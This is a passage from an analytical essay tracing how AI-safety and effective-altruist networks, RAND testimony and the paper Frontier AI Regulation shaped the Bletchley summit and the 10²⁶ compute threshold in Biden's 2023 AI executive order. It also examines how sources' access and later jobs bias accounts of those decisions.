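The recruitment part of this story is well supported, and the community itself gives a similar account. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Some of the growth came from public interest, but much of it came from deliberately recruiting and training people. But some of those people joined after ChatGPT's release, so the 2025 total overstates how many experts officials could have called on in early 2023.

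The community's influence on policy is harder to establish. Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which a group could have without anyone in government listening to it. They argue that the community is sure to have continued input into debates about AI because its members work throughout industry, academia and policy organizations, but people can contribute to a debate without winning it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, citing the study when it describes a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking".

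Ahmed told Overthink that the community's members are very divided over regulation, and that those who want to stop AI development until there are proper safeguards aren't particularly well funded. A divided community could still have persuaded officials that loss of control was worth discussing, but it could hardly have agreed on a law for them to pass.

She also said that many skeptics on the fringes of the community became worried when they saw what ChatGPT could do. She considers its release a marketing stunt, but also the main thing that changed. So even in her account, the network's fears spread to a wider public only because of a product that its members hadn't collectively planned.

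### A funder looks for experts and finds none

Effective altruists had challenged specialists in other fields before they became influential in AI. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares the movement's work on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. It combines three separate studies, which had included 177 interviews, and adds 40 more interviews. Of the total, 61 came from the study of AI safety and related movements.

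In tropical medicine, "neglected" diseases originally meant those that got less attention than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. An effective altruist with a degree in philosophy, politics and economics also counted those three as neglected because they were still underfunded, and another group used his work to help rank charities. Some people developing laboratory-grown meat complained that effective altruist donors were deciding how to spend money in a field they didn't understand. Both fields had established specialists who could object.

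The movement's largest funder thought AI safety had no such specialists. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said he knew little about AI research, and that few of the people who should know more than he did endorsed the organization's mission.

Bostrom's book and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute led Karnofsky to reconsider, and by 2015 he had changed his mind. Open Philanthropy carried out what it called a "shallow investigation", in which its staff talked informally with scientists and investors who were already warning the public about possible catastrophes. Karnofsky concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, was the place to look for expertise on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that nobody clearly qualified as an expert, but that he knew of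 no one who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

People could reasonably doubt that anyone was an expert on machines nobody had built. Those who have thought about a question the longest aren't necessarily right, and an investigation that starts with people who have raised the alarm will probably find more support for their view than one that starts with a random sample of AI researchers. Ahmed told Overthink that her more critical colleagues in computer science would look for expertise in systems engineering, the kind of work that makes aircraft safe. Systems engineering is a good way to test an AI system with a known use, but it's harder to apply to abilities a model doesn't have yet.

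Interviews by Taillandier and colleagues also help explain why officials would have heard little about catastrophe from university computer scientists. One professor called AI safety a fringe topic and said working on it would cost him funding he needed to support his students. A graduate student said the arguments had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people, not because of a technical result. An official who consulted people like these would have had good reason to think the specialists weren't worried.

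By May 2023 that official would have heard a different answer from Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent scientists. This is the best evidence that a change in expert opinion mattered. It also complicates the idea that the movement simply replaced recognized experts with its own, because some recognized experts had become worried themselves. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed people in and around the movement, but their AI research does not cover the conversations in which officials decided whom to believe.

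### From public engagement to risk management

Inga Ulnicane has studied official writing about AI from before and after ChatGPT's release. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues analyzed 49 AI policy documents. Policymakers presented good governance as a way to resolve public controversies. They had high hopes that public engagement would make AI development more diverse, representative and equal, but they weren't specific about how to stop vested interests from capturing the process or what to do if people couldn't agree.

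Three years later, *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) examined the first international initiatives on generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Bletchley summit. Officials now wrote mostly about managing risks. They said little about the purpose of AI or the direction innovation should take, gave the public a small role, and left a few developed countries in charge. Ulnicane calls this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix". She finds it paradoxical that so few people had a say in governing a technology that so many were using.

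Together, the two studies suggest that officials started to rely more on experts and less on the public, but the comparison isn't exact. Officials preparing a summit in a few months have less time to consult people than officials writing a national strategy, whatever they think about AI. Officials had also promised public engagement before 2023, but they may not have delivered it. Ulnicane also judges the initiatives by the standard of Responsible Innovation, an approach in which society helps decide what a new technology is for, so she would find fault even with a very successful system for preventing accidents.

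Risk management is also too broad a category to explain the attention to catastrophe, since it could cover biased hiring software, false news stories and escaped superintelligence. Matt Clifford told MPs that neither the G7 nor the OECD had put safety at the center of its work on AI. If the G7, the OECD and the Bletchley summit all framed AI as a risk, that framing can't explain why Bletchley concentrated on the most extreme risks.

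The word "safety" narrowed the subject further. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write that the simplest definition of the field would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organizations often think and talk. Under the simple definition, studying a welfare algorithm that wrongly denies benefits is safety work. Clifford had conceded the same about bias and misinformation.

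In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) analyzed how ideas influenced British AI policy and found that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She thinks that deciding which digital issues policymakers take up has become a distinct form of power, which people can use to reduce or worsen technology's effects.

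Ritchie and colleagues also say that ChatGPT made people doubt the government's approach, but they date British concern about catastrophic AI risks to around 2012, when DeepMind was making impressive progress. Debate about regulation at the time was mostly about bias and discrimination. On this account, more people took up an existing concern in 2023. The two accounts are compatible, since people can worry about a danger for a decade before anyone calls it a crisis.

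The events of March 2023 suggest that framing is not a complete explanation. The pause letter described AI as a possible threat to civilization a week before ministers published their white paper, and they kept their light-touch approach anyway. One week was too short to rewrite a white paper, so this doesn't refute Cheung. But it shows that the frame could be in the newspapers without immediately changing policy. To explain why Downing Street adopted the frame by late May, we still need to know who persuaded Sunak, or what made the same warning more believable two months later.

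### Three manifestos

Some scholars think shared stories about the future limit which policies governments consider. They call these stories sociotechnical imaginaries. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. For example, a government that imagines AI as the source of national greatness will probably see delaying its development as a loss.

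Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, used this idea to compare three camps in the debate over AI. They chose one text for each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Timnit Gebru works. They examined each text's vision of the future and its views on society, the role of science and technology, and how much power people have to change course.

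The three texts disagree about almost everything, but Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same structure in all of them. Each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people do what its writers recommend. MIRI's writers expect superintelligence to destroy humanity unless governments cooperate to build an "off switch" and halt development. Andreessen expects abundance if governments stay out of the way. DAIR's researchers expect AI to deepen existing inequalities unless the people it affects gain power over it, including the power to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this framing discourages governments from trying more modest policies and adjusting them as evidence comes in.

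This is a useful observation about manifestos, which are written to persuade people that they must choose now. It's less clear that the texts represent what governments heard. MIRI published the analyzed version in 2025, so it can't have influenced anyone in 2023. MIRI's position is also much stricter than that of many advocates who dealt with officials, some of whom wanted only testing and reporting. Jasanoff's definition also requires a vision that a whole community holds, and one organization's text is weak evidence of that.

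Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for similar assumptions in government policies. They argue that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order rests on the assumption that more compute means more capability and therefore more danger. They read the European Union's AI Act as reflecting a belief that officials can identify risky uses in advance. They view Britain's AI Security Institute more favorably, crediting it with studying both speculative dangers and observable harms.

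A policy can match a story about AI without being based on it. For example, Ben Buchanan first valued compute as leverage over China, and officials may also have chosen it because they could count it. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else, and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.

Bareis and Katzenbach found in 2022 that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Safety advocates therefore didn't need to convince governments that very powerful AI was coming, only that it might go badly.

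### Following an idea into government

These scholars mostly study the beginning or the end of the process. Ahmed's team can show that people discussed loss of control on forums and then took jobs in policy organizations. Cheung and Ulnicane can show how governments described AI afterward. Neither covers the meeting where an official heard the idea, compared it with others and put it in a draft.

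The gap is smaller for the European Union. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that AI researchers contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, and that their work led to European ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Margrethe Vestager, a member of the European Commission, then strongly indicated that the coming regulation would build on this work. In a study that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, Bakiner analyzed 302 responses to the Commission's draft and found that the responding groups disagreed with lawmakers about what form legal oversight should take.

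There is no comparable set of written responses for Sunak's private decision to hold a summit. A researcher would need his briefing papers, a list of the experts his office consulted, and ideally a list of those it considered but didn't invite. If his advisers had consulted a wide range of experts and chosen the most worried ones, that would suggest they already wanted a summit on extreme risks. If they had known only one network, the experts would deserve more of the credit or blame.

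The European example also counts against the claim that governments ignored AI experts before 2023. Governments listened to many experts, mostly about ethics and trust.

### Experts studying rival experts

*Activism by the AI Community* lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on safety, and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, as products of the same community. By 2024 many people in such organizations saw one another as competitors for officials' attention. Ahmed had worked at AI Now, according to her biography at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. She told Overthink that she doesn't accept the usual labels and has never understood why people treat AI ethics and AI safety as opposites. But she told Hendrix that politicians were giving in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety and putting off problems they could solve.

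Her study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix she was part of what might be called the AI ethics community. She and her coeditor, Jacob Metcalf, collected papers that had struggled to find a publisher, and the contributors helped review one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had discouraged some contributors from naming power or had found them too negative about the community.

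Reviewers who share a writer's suspicions are less likely to ask whether the evidence supports a claim about influence, though the editors may be right that computer science journals and conferences resist this kind of criticism. This matters mostly for the claim that the community has had a large influence on governments, because readers can check Ahmed's description of forums and career advice, and 80,000 Hours partly confirms it.

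Ahmed described a similar problem among the people she studied. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had found forum posts advising people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism or not mention it. Outsiders would then have trouble seeing that several apparently separate experts belonged to the same network, and an official could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

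The community under study has responded surprisingly mildly. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader complained of large blocks of text and couldn't find the main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a more substantial answer. It accepts that a close-knit community relying on trust and reputation risks thinking alike, and proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials publicly, document their work and disclose adversarial testing results so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Transformer similarly suggests that safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths when they built their own institutions.

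The code would help officials judge whether an experiment was sound, but it would help them less in deciding how much weight to give a danger that no experiment can yet demonstrate. Matthew Macines, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, is studying that question with epistemic community theory, which Ahmed's team used to examine the community critically. He wants to refine the theory so that policymakers can tell when they ought to defer to experts on AI, according to ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*. But he starts from the position that policymakers should assume the worried researchers are broadly right because the possible losses are so large, which Ahmed would probably want him to establish first.

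## One decision in several accounts, the US executive order of October 2023

Researchers who study expert networks can seldom trace an idea from an expert to a government's text. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, offers a better chance to do so than most decisions of that year. Several people who may have influenced it had already put their proposals in writing, so we can compare their dates and wording with the order's. White House staff, civil rights groups, critics of AI companies and opponents of effective altruism give different accounts of where the order came from.

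### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains the strictest rules for AI developers. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest models, including their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of safety tests.

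Until the department set its own technical conditions, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower and less than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

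Section 4.2 didn't require a license or let officials block a release. But the order did name loss of control as a danger. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" gives three examples of what such a model might do: help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

Much of the rest of the order concerned other subjects, including competition, tenant screening, public benefits, consumer protection and the labeling of AI-generated content. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, police surveillance and predictive policing. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers and study how the government could support workers who lost their jobs to AI. These parts mostly required agencies to write reports or guidance and only "encouraged" independent regulators to act.

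### The president's interest

On the day Biden signed the order, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press story based largely on interviews with his staff. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing how a program could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. At Camp David, Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. The final review of the order was scheduled for 30 minutes and took 70.

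*The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) starts the story in March 2023, when Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what AI could do. Levy attributes this to ChatGPT, which "had stunned the world". Aides to Barack Obama and Biden said Obama also played a part. According to TheBlaze, citing an NBC News report, Biden asked Obama in the summer to consult with his team, and Obama gave his views on the order to Reed, Jake Sullivan and Jeff Zients, the chief of staff.

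Staff have an obvious reason to describe their president as curious and engaged, but one part of the story matches the order's text well. The Associated Press reported that Biden made labeling a priority because of the possibility of fake images and sounds, and section 4.5 orders the Commerce Department to study watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. Biden's concern probably wasn't the only source of that section, because the companies had promised in July to develop watermarks.

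The stories Biden's staff told don't explain the reporting rule. A voice-cloning program needs far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so someone worried mainly about scams would not have chosen that threshold. The idea can't have come from the film either, because a witness proposed the rule to the Senate in April and the film came out in July. Biden's alarm may explain why he issued a sweeping order, but other people decided what its section on frontier AI would contain.

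### What civil rights groups could claim

Fortune reported that the White House was under significant pressure from labor and civil rights groups to deal with AI's "real-world harms". The American Civil Liberties Union met with officials, and in June Biden told a group of advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's view that the order's "vast scale" suggested an attempt to paper over tension between rival factions, some of them influential Democrats.

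The order's text supports the advocates' claim to have had some influence. It cites the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as something the administration would build on, and it has a section on equity and civil rights. But the *Blueprint* came from Biden's own science office, so we can't tell how much the meetings with outside groups added to what officials already intended.

The advocates did less well in the rules for frontier models. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July commitments, companies agreed to pay particular attention to five subjects when testing models: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; the use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The order's interim list of test results that companies had to report contains close versions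 of the first four, in the same sequence, but leaves out societal risks.

That looks like copying with a deliberate omission. Officials may have thought that existing civil rights law and the order's other sections covered bias, or that reports on bioweapons were easier to justify under a defense statute than reports on discrimination. Either way, a company could comply with the interim rule without telling the government anything about bias.

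Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the *Blueprint*, told the Associated Press that one of the hardest problems was law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border. The order called mainly for reports and recommendations on that subject. In *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, Keegan (2023) annotated the White House's fact sheet with problems that had led to the new rules. Read that way, the order could be seen as mainly a response to known harms, which fairly describes many of its pages but not section 4.2.

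### RAND's role and its reply

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz summarized the report in a 2024 letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. By his account, a senior information scientist and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The scientist was probably Jeff Alstott, who had used that title for himself when addressing the Senate. Cruz also wrote that Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had acknowledged before the signing that RAND was helping.

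By Cruz's account, a RAND spokesperson told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true if Matheny's staff did the work without him. The disagreement is over how far "initial recommendations" differ from "substantial" drafts, and nobody has published the documents that would show this.

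Cruz was trying to discredit the order, which he called part of a plan to restrict speech. But readers can check his letter's claim that the order "captures all six" recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed it.

The order matched only part of what Alstott (2023) recommended in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He wanted the government to learn about large computing clusters, and the order required that. He also wanted cluster owners to check the identity of anyone doing a very large computation, but the order proposed such checks only for foreign customers of American cloud companies. He would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to guard them against theft, while the order required them only to report what they were doing to prevent it.

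Alstott's third recommendation was the strictest. He wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and he suggested that unsafe models could be held back. Section 4.2 includes neither this review nor the "safe harbor" he proposed for companies to share safety problems. His last two recommendations would have made sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and screen any fragment longer than 50 base pairs. The order instead asked officials to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund life sciences to make their grantees buy from suppliers who followed it.

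So the order covered most of Alstott's subjects but usually weakened his remedies. We would expect this if RAND supplied ideas or early drafts and officials then cut them down to what they could do without Congress. Officials could also have influenced Alstott. If RAND was already working with the White House in September, he may have been recommending to the Senate some things he knew officials were considering. He and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House, so they would have known some of the drafters.

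### Where 10²⁶ came from

RAND's earlier testimony is better evidence of its influence because it came long before the order. On March 8, Matheny (2023) suggested in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* that the government consider tracking high-performance computing hardware and its uses, though he gave no threshold.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, his April 19 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Matheny (2023) proposed a measure very close to section 4.2 of the order. The government would use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example for a training run was 10²⁷ "bit operations". In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, his June 22 testimony to the House science committee, Matheny (2023) lowered the example to 10²⁶ operations.

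The change may have been mostly a change of units. If bit operations are counted by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each value, 10²⁷ bit operations equal about 6 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers, which is close to the later figure.

In her history of OpenAI, Karen Hao points instead to the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. Critics have concluded that the idea of compute thresholds came from the laboratories and their allies. *Frontier AI Regulation* does give 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it thanks Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for feedback. It also says that listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

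Matheny used the number in public before the paper came out, so we can't simply credit the paper with it. But the contributors had discussed a draft at a workshop, and Matheny could have heard the figure from one of them. Matheny and the contributors could also have taken it from someone else. Later writers tend to cite the papers. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) credits *Frontier AI Regulation* and two other works with the approach of basing scrutiny on compute, and says 10²⁶ has become a standard.

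The general idea is older than either. Ben Buchanan had argued in 2020 that compute was the best thing for governments to control, although he was thinking about China. In April 2023 Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, which he said gave his own views, not Open Philanthropy's. He proposed export controls on models trained with, for instance, as much compute as $1 billion could buy, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). GovAI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a submission to the White House science office, called compute "a particularly promising node" for governing frontier AI. By the time officials wrote the order, several people in this network had given the government roughly the same advice.

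The paper's influence on the order is clearest in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, not in the threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists four examples of dangerous abilities, including evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order uses the same phrase with "or" in place of "and". It also includes close versions of the paper's examples about non-experts making weapons and about hacking, but omits the one about personalized disinformation. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, so whoever drafted the definition had probably read the paper or was working from a text its writers had also used.

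This supports the critics' account of whose ideas got into the order, but it's weaker evidence that the companies got what they wanted. Their July commitments contained no compute threshold and covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a limit that CNAS (2023) connected with the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Alstott described the order's main threshold, 10²⁶ operations, as several times larger than any system yet made, so it also excluded existing models. That suited the companies, but also officials who wanted to prepare for the next generation of models without burdening everyone else.

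The cluster threshold suggests that the order was not simply copied from RAND's suggestions. Matheny's example was 1,000 AI chips and Alstott's was 10,000. The best chips of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the order's cutoff of 10²⁰ equals about 100,000 chips. Someone in the government, or advising it, chose a much more lenient number than RAND had suggested in public.

Buchanan has said companies didn't know the reporting requirement was coming. They may not have known what the White House had decided, but the idea can't have surprised them much. Matheny had proposed it in open hearings, and some of their employees had contributed to a paper that recommended "registration and reporting requirements".

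### Did effective altruists write it?

Accelerationists and other opponents have turned RAND's involvement into the claim that effective altruists wrote the order, though published versions are often vaguer. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) accuses groups funded by Open Philanthropy of building a "pipeline" into the administration for people like the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. But Christiano's job was at the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up after Biden signed the order, so his appointment is not evidence of who drafted it.

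The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* says that RAND "heavily shaped" the order. An editor's note adds that the story "has been updated to correct that the RAND Corporation drafted" it. The note could mean that the editors withdrew the claim that RAND drafted the order or that they added it, and a hurried reader could easily come away believing the claim.

Fox News cited the order's statement that harnessing AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks" as a sign of effective altruist thinking. Almost anyone who wanted any AI regulation could have written that. The sentence before it lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security, most of which are not the movement's usual priorities.

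The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people funded by or close to the movement's largest donor proposed the method, the number and some of the wording of the rules for frontier models. Their proposals don't account for the sections on workers, civil rights and consumers. Nor do they explain the use of the Defense Production Act to someone who thinks it was the wrong statute. The Mercatus Center, which favors free markets, argues that presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises and that Biden stretched it to regulate AI. Matheny had suggested the act in April, but White House lawyers still had to decide that they could defend using it.

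| Claim | Who makes it | Document to check it against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's worry about fakes influenced the order | The Associated Press, in Fortune | Section 4.5, on labeling | Supported |
| The *Blueprint* influenced the order | Civil rights advocates | Sections 2(d) and 7 | Supported |
| RAND's proposals reached section 4 | Politico, cited by the Senate Commerce Committee | Matheny's April testimony | Supported |
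| RAND wrote much of section 4 | The same report | No public draft | Undecided |
| AI companies originated the 10²⁶ threshold | Critics of the companies | Matheny's June testimony, which predates *Frontier AI Regulation* | Undecided |
| Effective altruists wrote the whole order | Accelerationists | The sections on labor, consumers and civil rights | Unsupported |

### Records that could settle the rest

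RAND could answer some of these questions now. In September 2024 Cruz asked it to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order. The most useful documents would be the drafts RAND sent and the accompanying emails, which could show whether the White House had already decided on a reporting rule when it asked RAND for technical language. If so, RAND was acting as a consultant. But if RAND sent the language first and then persuaded officials to use it, Politico's headline, if anything, understated RAND's role.

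The government's drafts will take longer to appear. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's White House records from the National Archives in January 2030, and he can keep some of them closed, including confidential advice, until January 2037. The public can already request federal agencies' records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how the Washington Examiner got the papers on Matheny's hiring of Buchanan. But hiring records don't show who wrote which parts of the order, and agencies can often withhold drafts as part of their internal deliberations.

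In January 2025 the White House under President Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order. Records of that review might show how agencies carried out the reporting rule, though probably not where the rule came from.

A historian with a dated series of drafts could see when the biological threshold of 10²³ first appeared, who removed bias from the list of tests, and whether the text ever included anything like Alstott's independent review. The drafts could also help show where the main threshold of 10²⁶ came from. If that number was already in a White House draft before June 22, 2023, Matheny may have been repeating the government's number to Congress.

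## How an author's position and sources shape the account

Until the drafts of President Biden's executive order become public, readers have to rely mostly on people who took part in the decisions of 2023 and on writers who interviewed them. Nearly all of these people had some stake in the story. A stake can change an account without anyone lying, because it affects whom a writer can talk to, where the story starts and what witnesses remember.

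### Who agreed to talk

Just before Keach Hagey's and Karen Hao's books about OpenAI came out in May 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that he and the company had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. He complained of people "so intent on twisting things", but said these two authors were trying to get it right. He didn't name Hao, but she told Big Think that he was basically telling people not to read her book, *Empire of AI*, and that his post got it a lot of attention.

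OpenAI first agreed to cooperate with Hao on her book but changed its mind after almost six months of negotiations, she said in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), a copy of a Mashable interview. She hesitated to contact the company's employees during the negotiations, and began to wonder whether OpenAI was holding out the prospect of interviews to limit how many people she approached. After it refused, she reported more aggressively, and she thinks the book is better for it.

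Hao's critical views came before OpenAI shut her out, and probably influenced its decision. She had been writing about AI as a form of colonialism since 2020, and she told the company at the start that she would be critical. When a company chooses which authors to help, comparing authors with and without access will exaggerate the effect of access on what they write.

Access to insiders can still harm reporting. Dean Starkman, who studied the business press before the 2008 financial crisis, contrasts access journalism, which passes on what powerful people say, with accountability journalism, which investigates what they do. Indie Auto's *The crucial difference between access and accountability journalism* (2020) quotes a summary of his distinction. According to ProMarket, the crash surprised financial journalists because their sources, mostly industry insiders, had told them everything was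 fine.

In 2023, AI insiders were saying nearly the opposite. A reporter who relied on them might not have become complacent, but might well have come to share their view that AI was immensely powerful and that its builders were the ones to ask about it. Hao told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that access journalism is still hugely common because struggling publications depend on scoops.

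Access also has advantages. *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* suggests that well-connected reporters may be more accurate because they know more, or may feel obliged to repay their sources with kind coverage. Hagey's book shows signs of both. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* calls it the authorized version but "no hagiography", since it recounts how colleagues at Loopt twice tried to get Altman fired. The reviewer thought Hagey explained away some of Altman's behavior as a dislike of conflict, whereas Hao accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission.

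Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao's book corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's. This is reassuring, but some of the same former executives and board members may have talked to both authors, in which case the books are not fully independent.

### Where the story starts

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Sebastian Mallaby asked Chris McGuire how Biden's officials had ranked AI's risks after ChatGPT came out, and McGuire replied that it would help to go back another year. An account that starts in 2021, rather than with ChatGPT, presents the officials as acting on a theory about AI instead of reacting to a product that everyone else had noticed too.

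Ben Buchanan starts his account in 2020, when the evidence on scaling convinced him that compute would decide who led in AI. But his article from that year, as reprinted by Majalla, mentions that in 2018 the Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of a $150 million chipmaking machine to China. If the account starts in 2018, rivalry with China comes first and the scaling laws give officials one more reason to act on it.

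The first event in an account tends to look like the cause of the rest. A simple check is to start the account a year or two earlier and see whether the supposed cause still comes before the change. This check weakens the case that Altman's dinner with members of Congress in May 2023 was the cause, because Jason Matheny had proposed a reporting rule to the Senate a month earlier.

### Reporting from one capital

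In the autumn of 2023, Politico published separate investigations of how people linked to effective altruism had gained influence in the US and British governments. Brendan Bordelon found them in congressional offices in Washington, and Laurie Clarke looked at their influence on Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Will Dunn's New Statesman article about Downing Street described veterans of the Brexit campaign as playing a large part.

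A reporter who covers one government will naturally find most of the causes inside it. But a local cause, such as Brexit or a Senate fellow's influence, can't explain both Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit. Several governments changed course within months of one another, so at least part of the cause was probably something they had in common, which a reporter in one capital has less reason to look for.

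Hao deliberately reported from outside these capitals. She told Creative Collaboration that people can't understand AI's place in society from its "centers of power" alone, and she wrote about communities in the Global South that it harms. That choice helps explain why she sees the attention to extinction as a diversion. Her approach was well suited to finding out whom governments were overlooking, but not what had persuaded a prime minister.

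### Jobs after government

Many of the officials who tell this story have since worked for AI companies. Buchanan is a professor at Johns Hopkins, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. In May 2025, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that he had also been advising Anthropic. The company had hired Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the chip controls. By February 2026, Chhabra was also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy center at Stanford, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026).

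Sunak has taken more posts than any of them. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi*, a record from the committee that advised former British ministers on new jobs, lists Goldman Sachs, Microsoft, Anthropic, Hoover and a speakers' agency, among others. He is giving his pay from Microsoft and Anthropic to charity, according to CEO Insights India. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he was still in Parliament and had not moved to California, despite skeptics' predictions. His former adviser Liam Booth-Smith also joined Anthropic, according to TechRound's *Former PM Rishi Sunak Joins Microsoft and Anthropic*.

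When Anthropic announced Sunak's role, it called him one of the first world leaders to recognize what AI could do, and cited the Bletchley summit. He and the company now look better if people remember the summit as farsighted. Sunak is donating his pay, which removes the financial motive, but he still has an interest in his reputation.

These moves aren't limited to Democrats or to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped develop the Trump administration's early AI policies, told Axios that he would lead a new team at OpenAI (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

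Buchanan's 2025 job at Anthropic is weak evidence of why he acted in 2022. He argued for restricting chips before Anthropic existed, so the company may have wanted him because it already agreed with him. An official could also act in the hope of a future job, but this is more plausible for the executive order of October 2023 than for the chip controls. Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021, raised only $124 million, according to the Washington Examiner, but by the autumn of 2023 its chief executive had met the British prime minister.

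A former official's later job matters more for how he tells the story. In a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan praised the scaling-laws paper by Anthropic's future founders, which his 2020 article had left out. ChinaTalk's introduction mentioned his university and his time in the White House but not his work for Anthropic, which may have ended by then. The paper was important, as many people with no ties to Anthropic say, but readers should know about his connection to the company when deciding how much weight to give his praise.

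Donors have similar interests. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 Dustin Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This means he no longer profits personally, but as long as the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

### Hindsight

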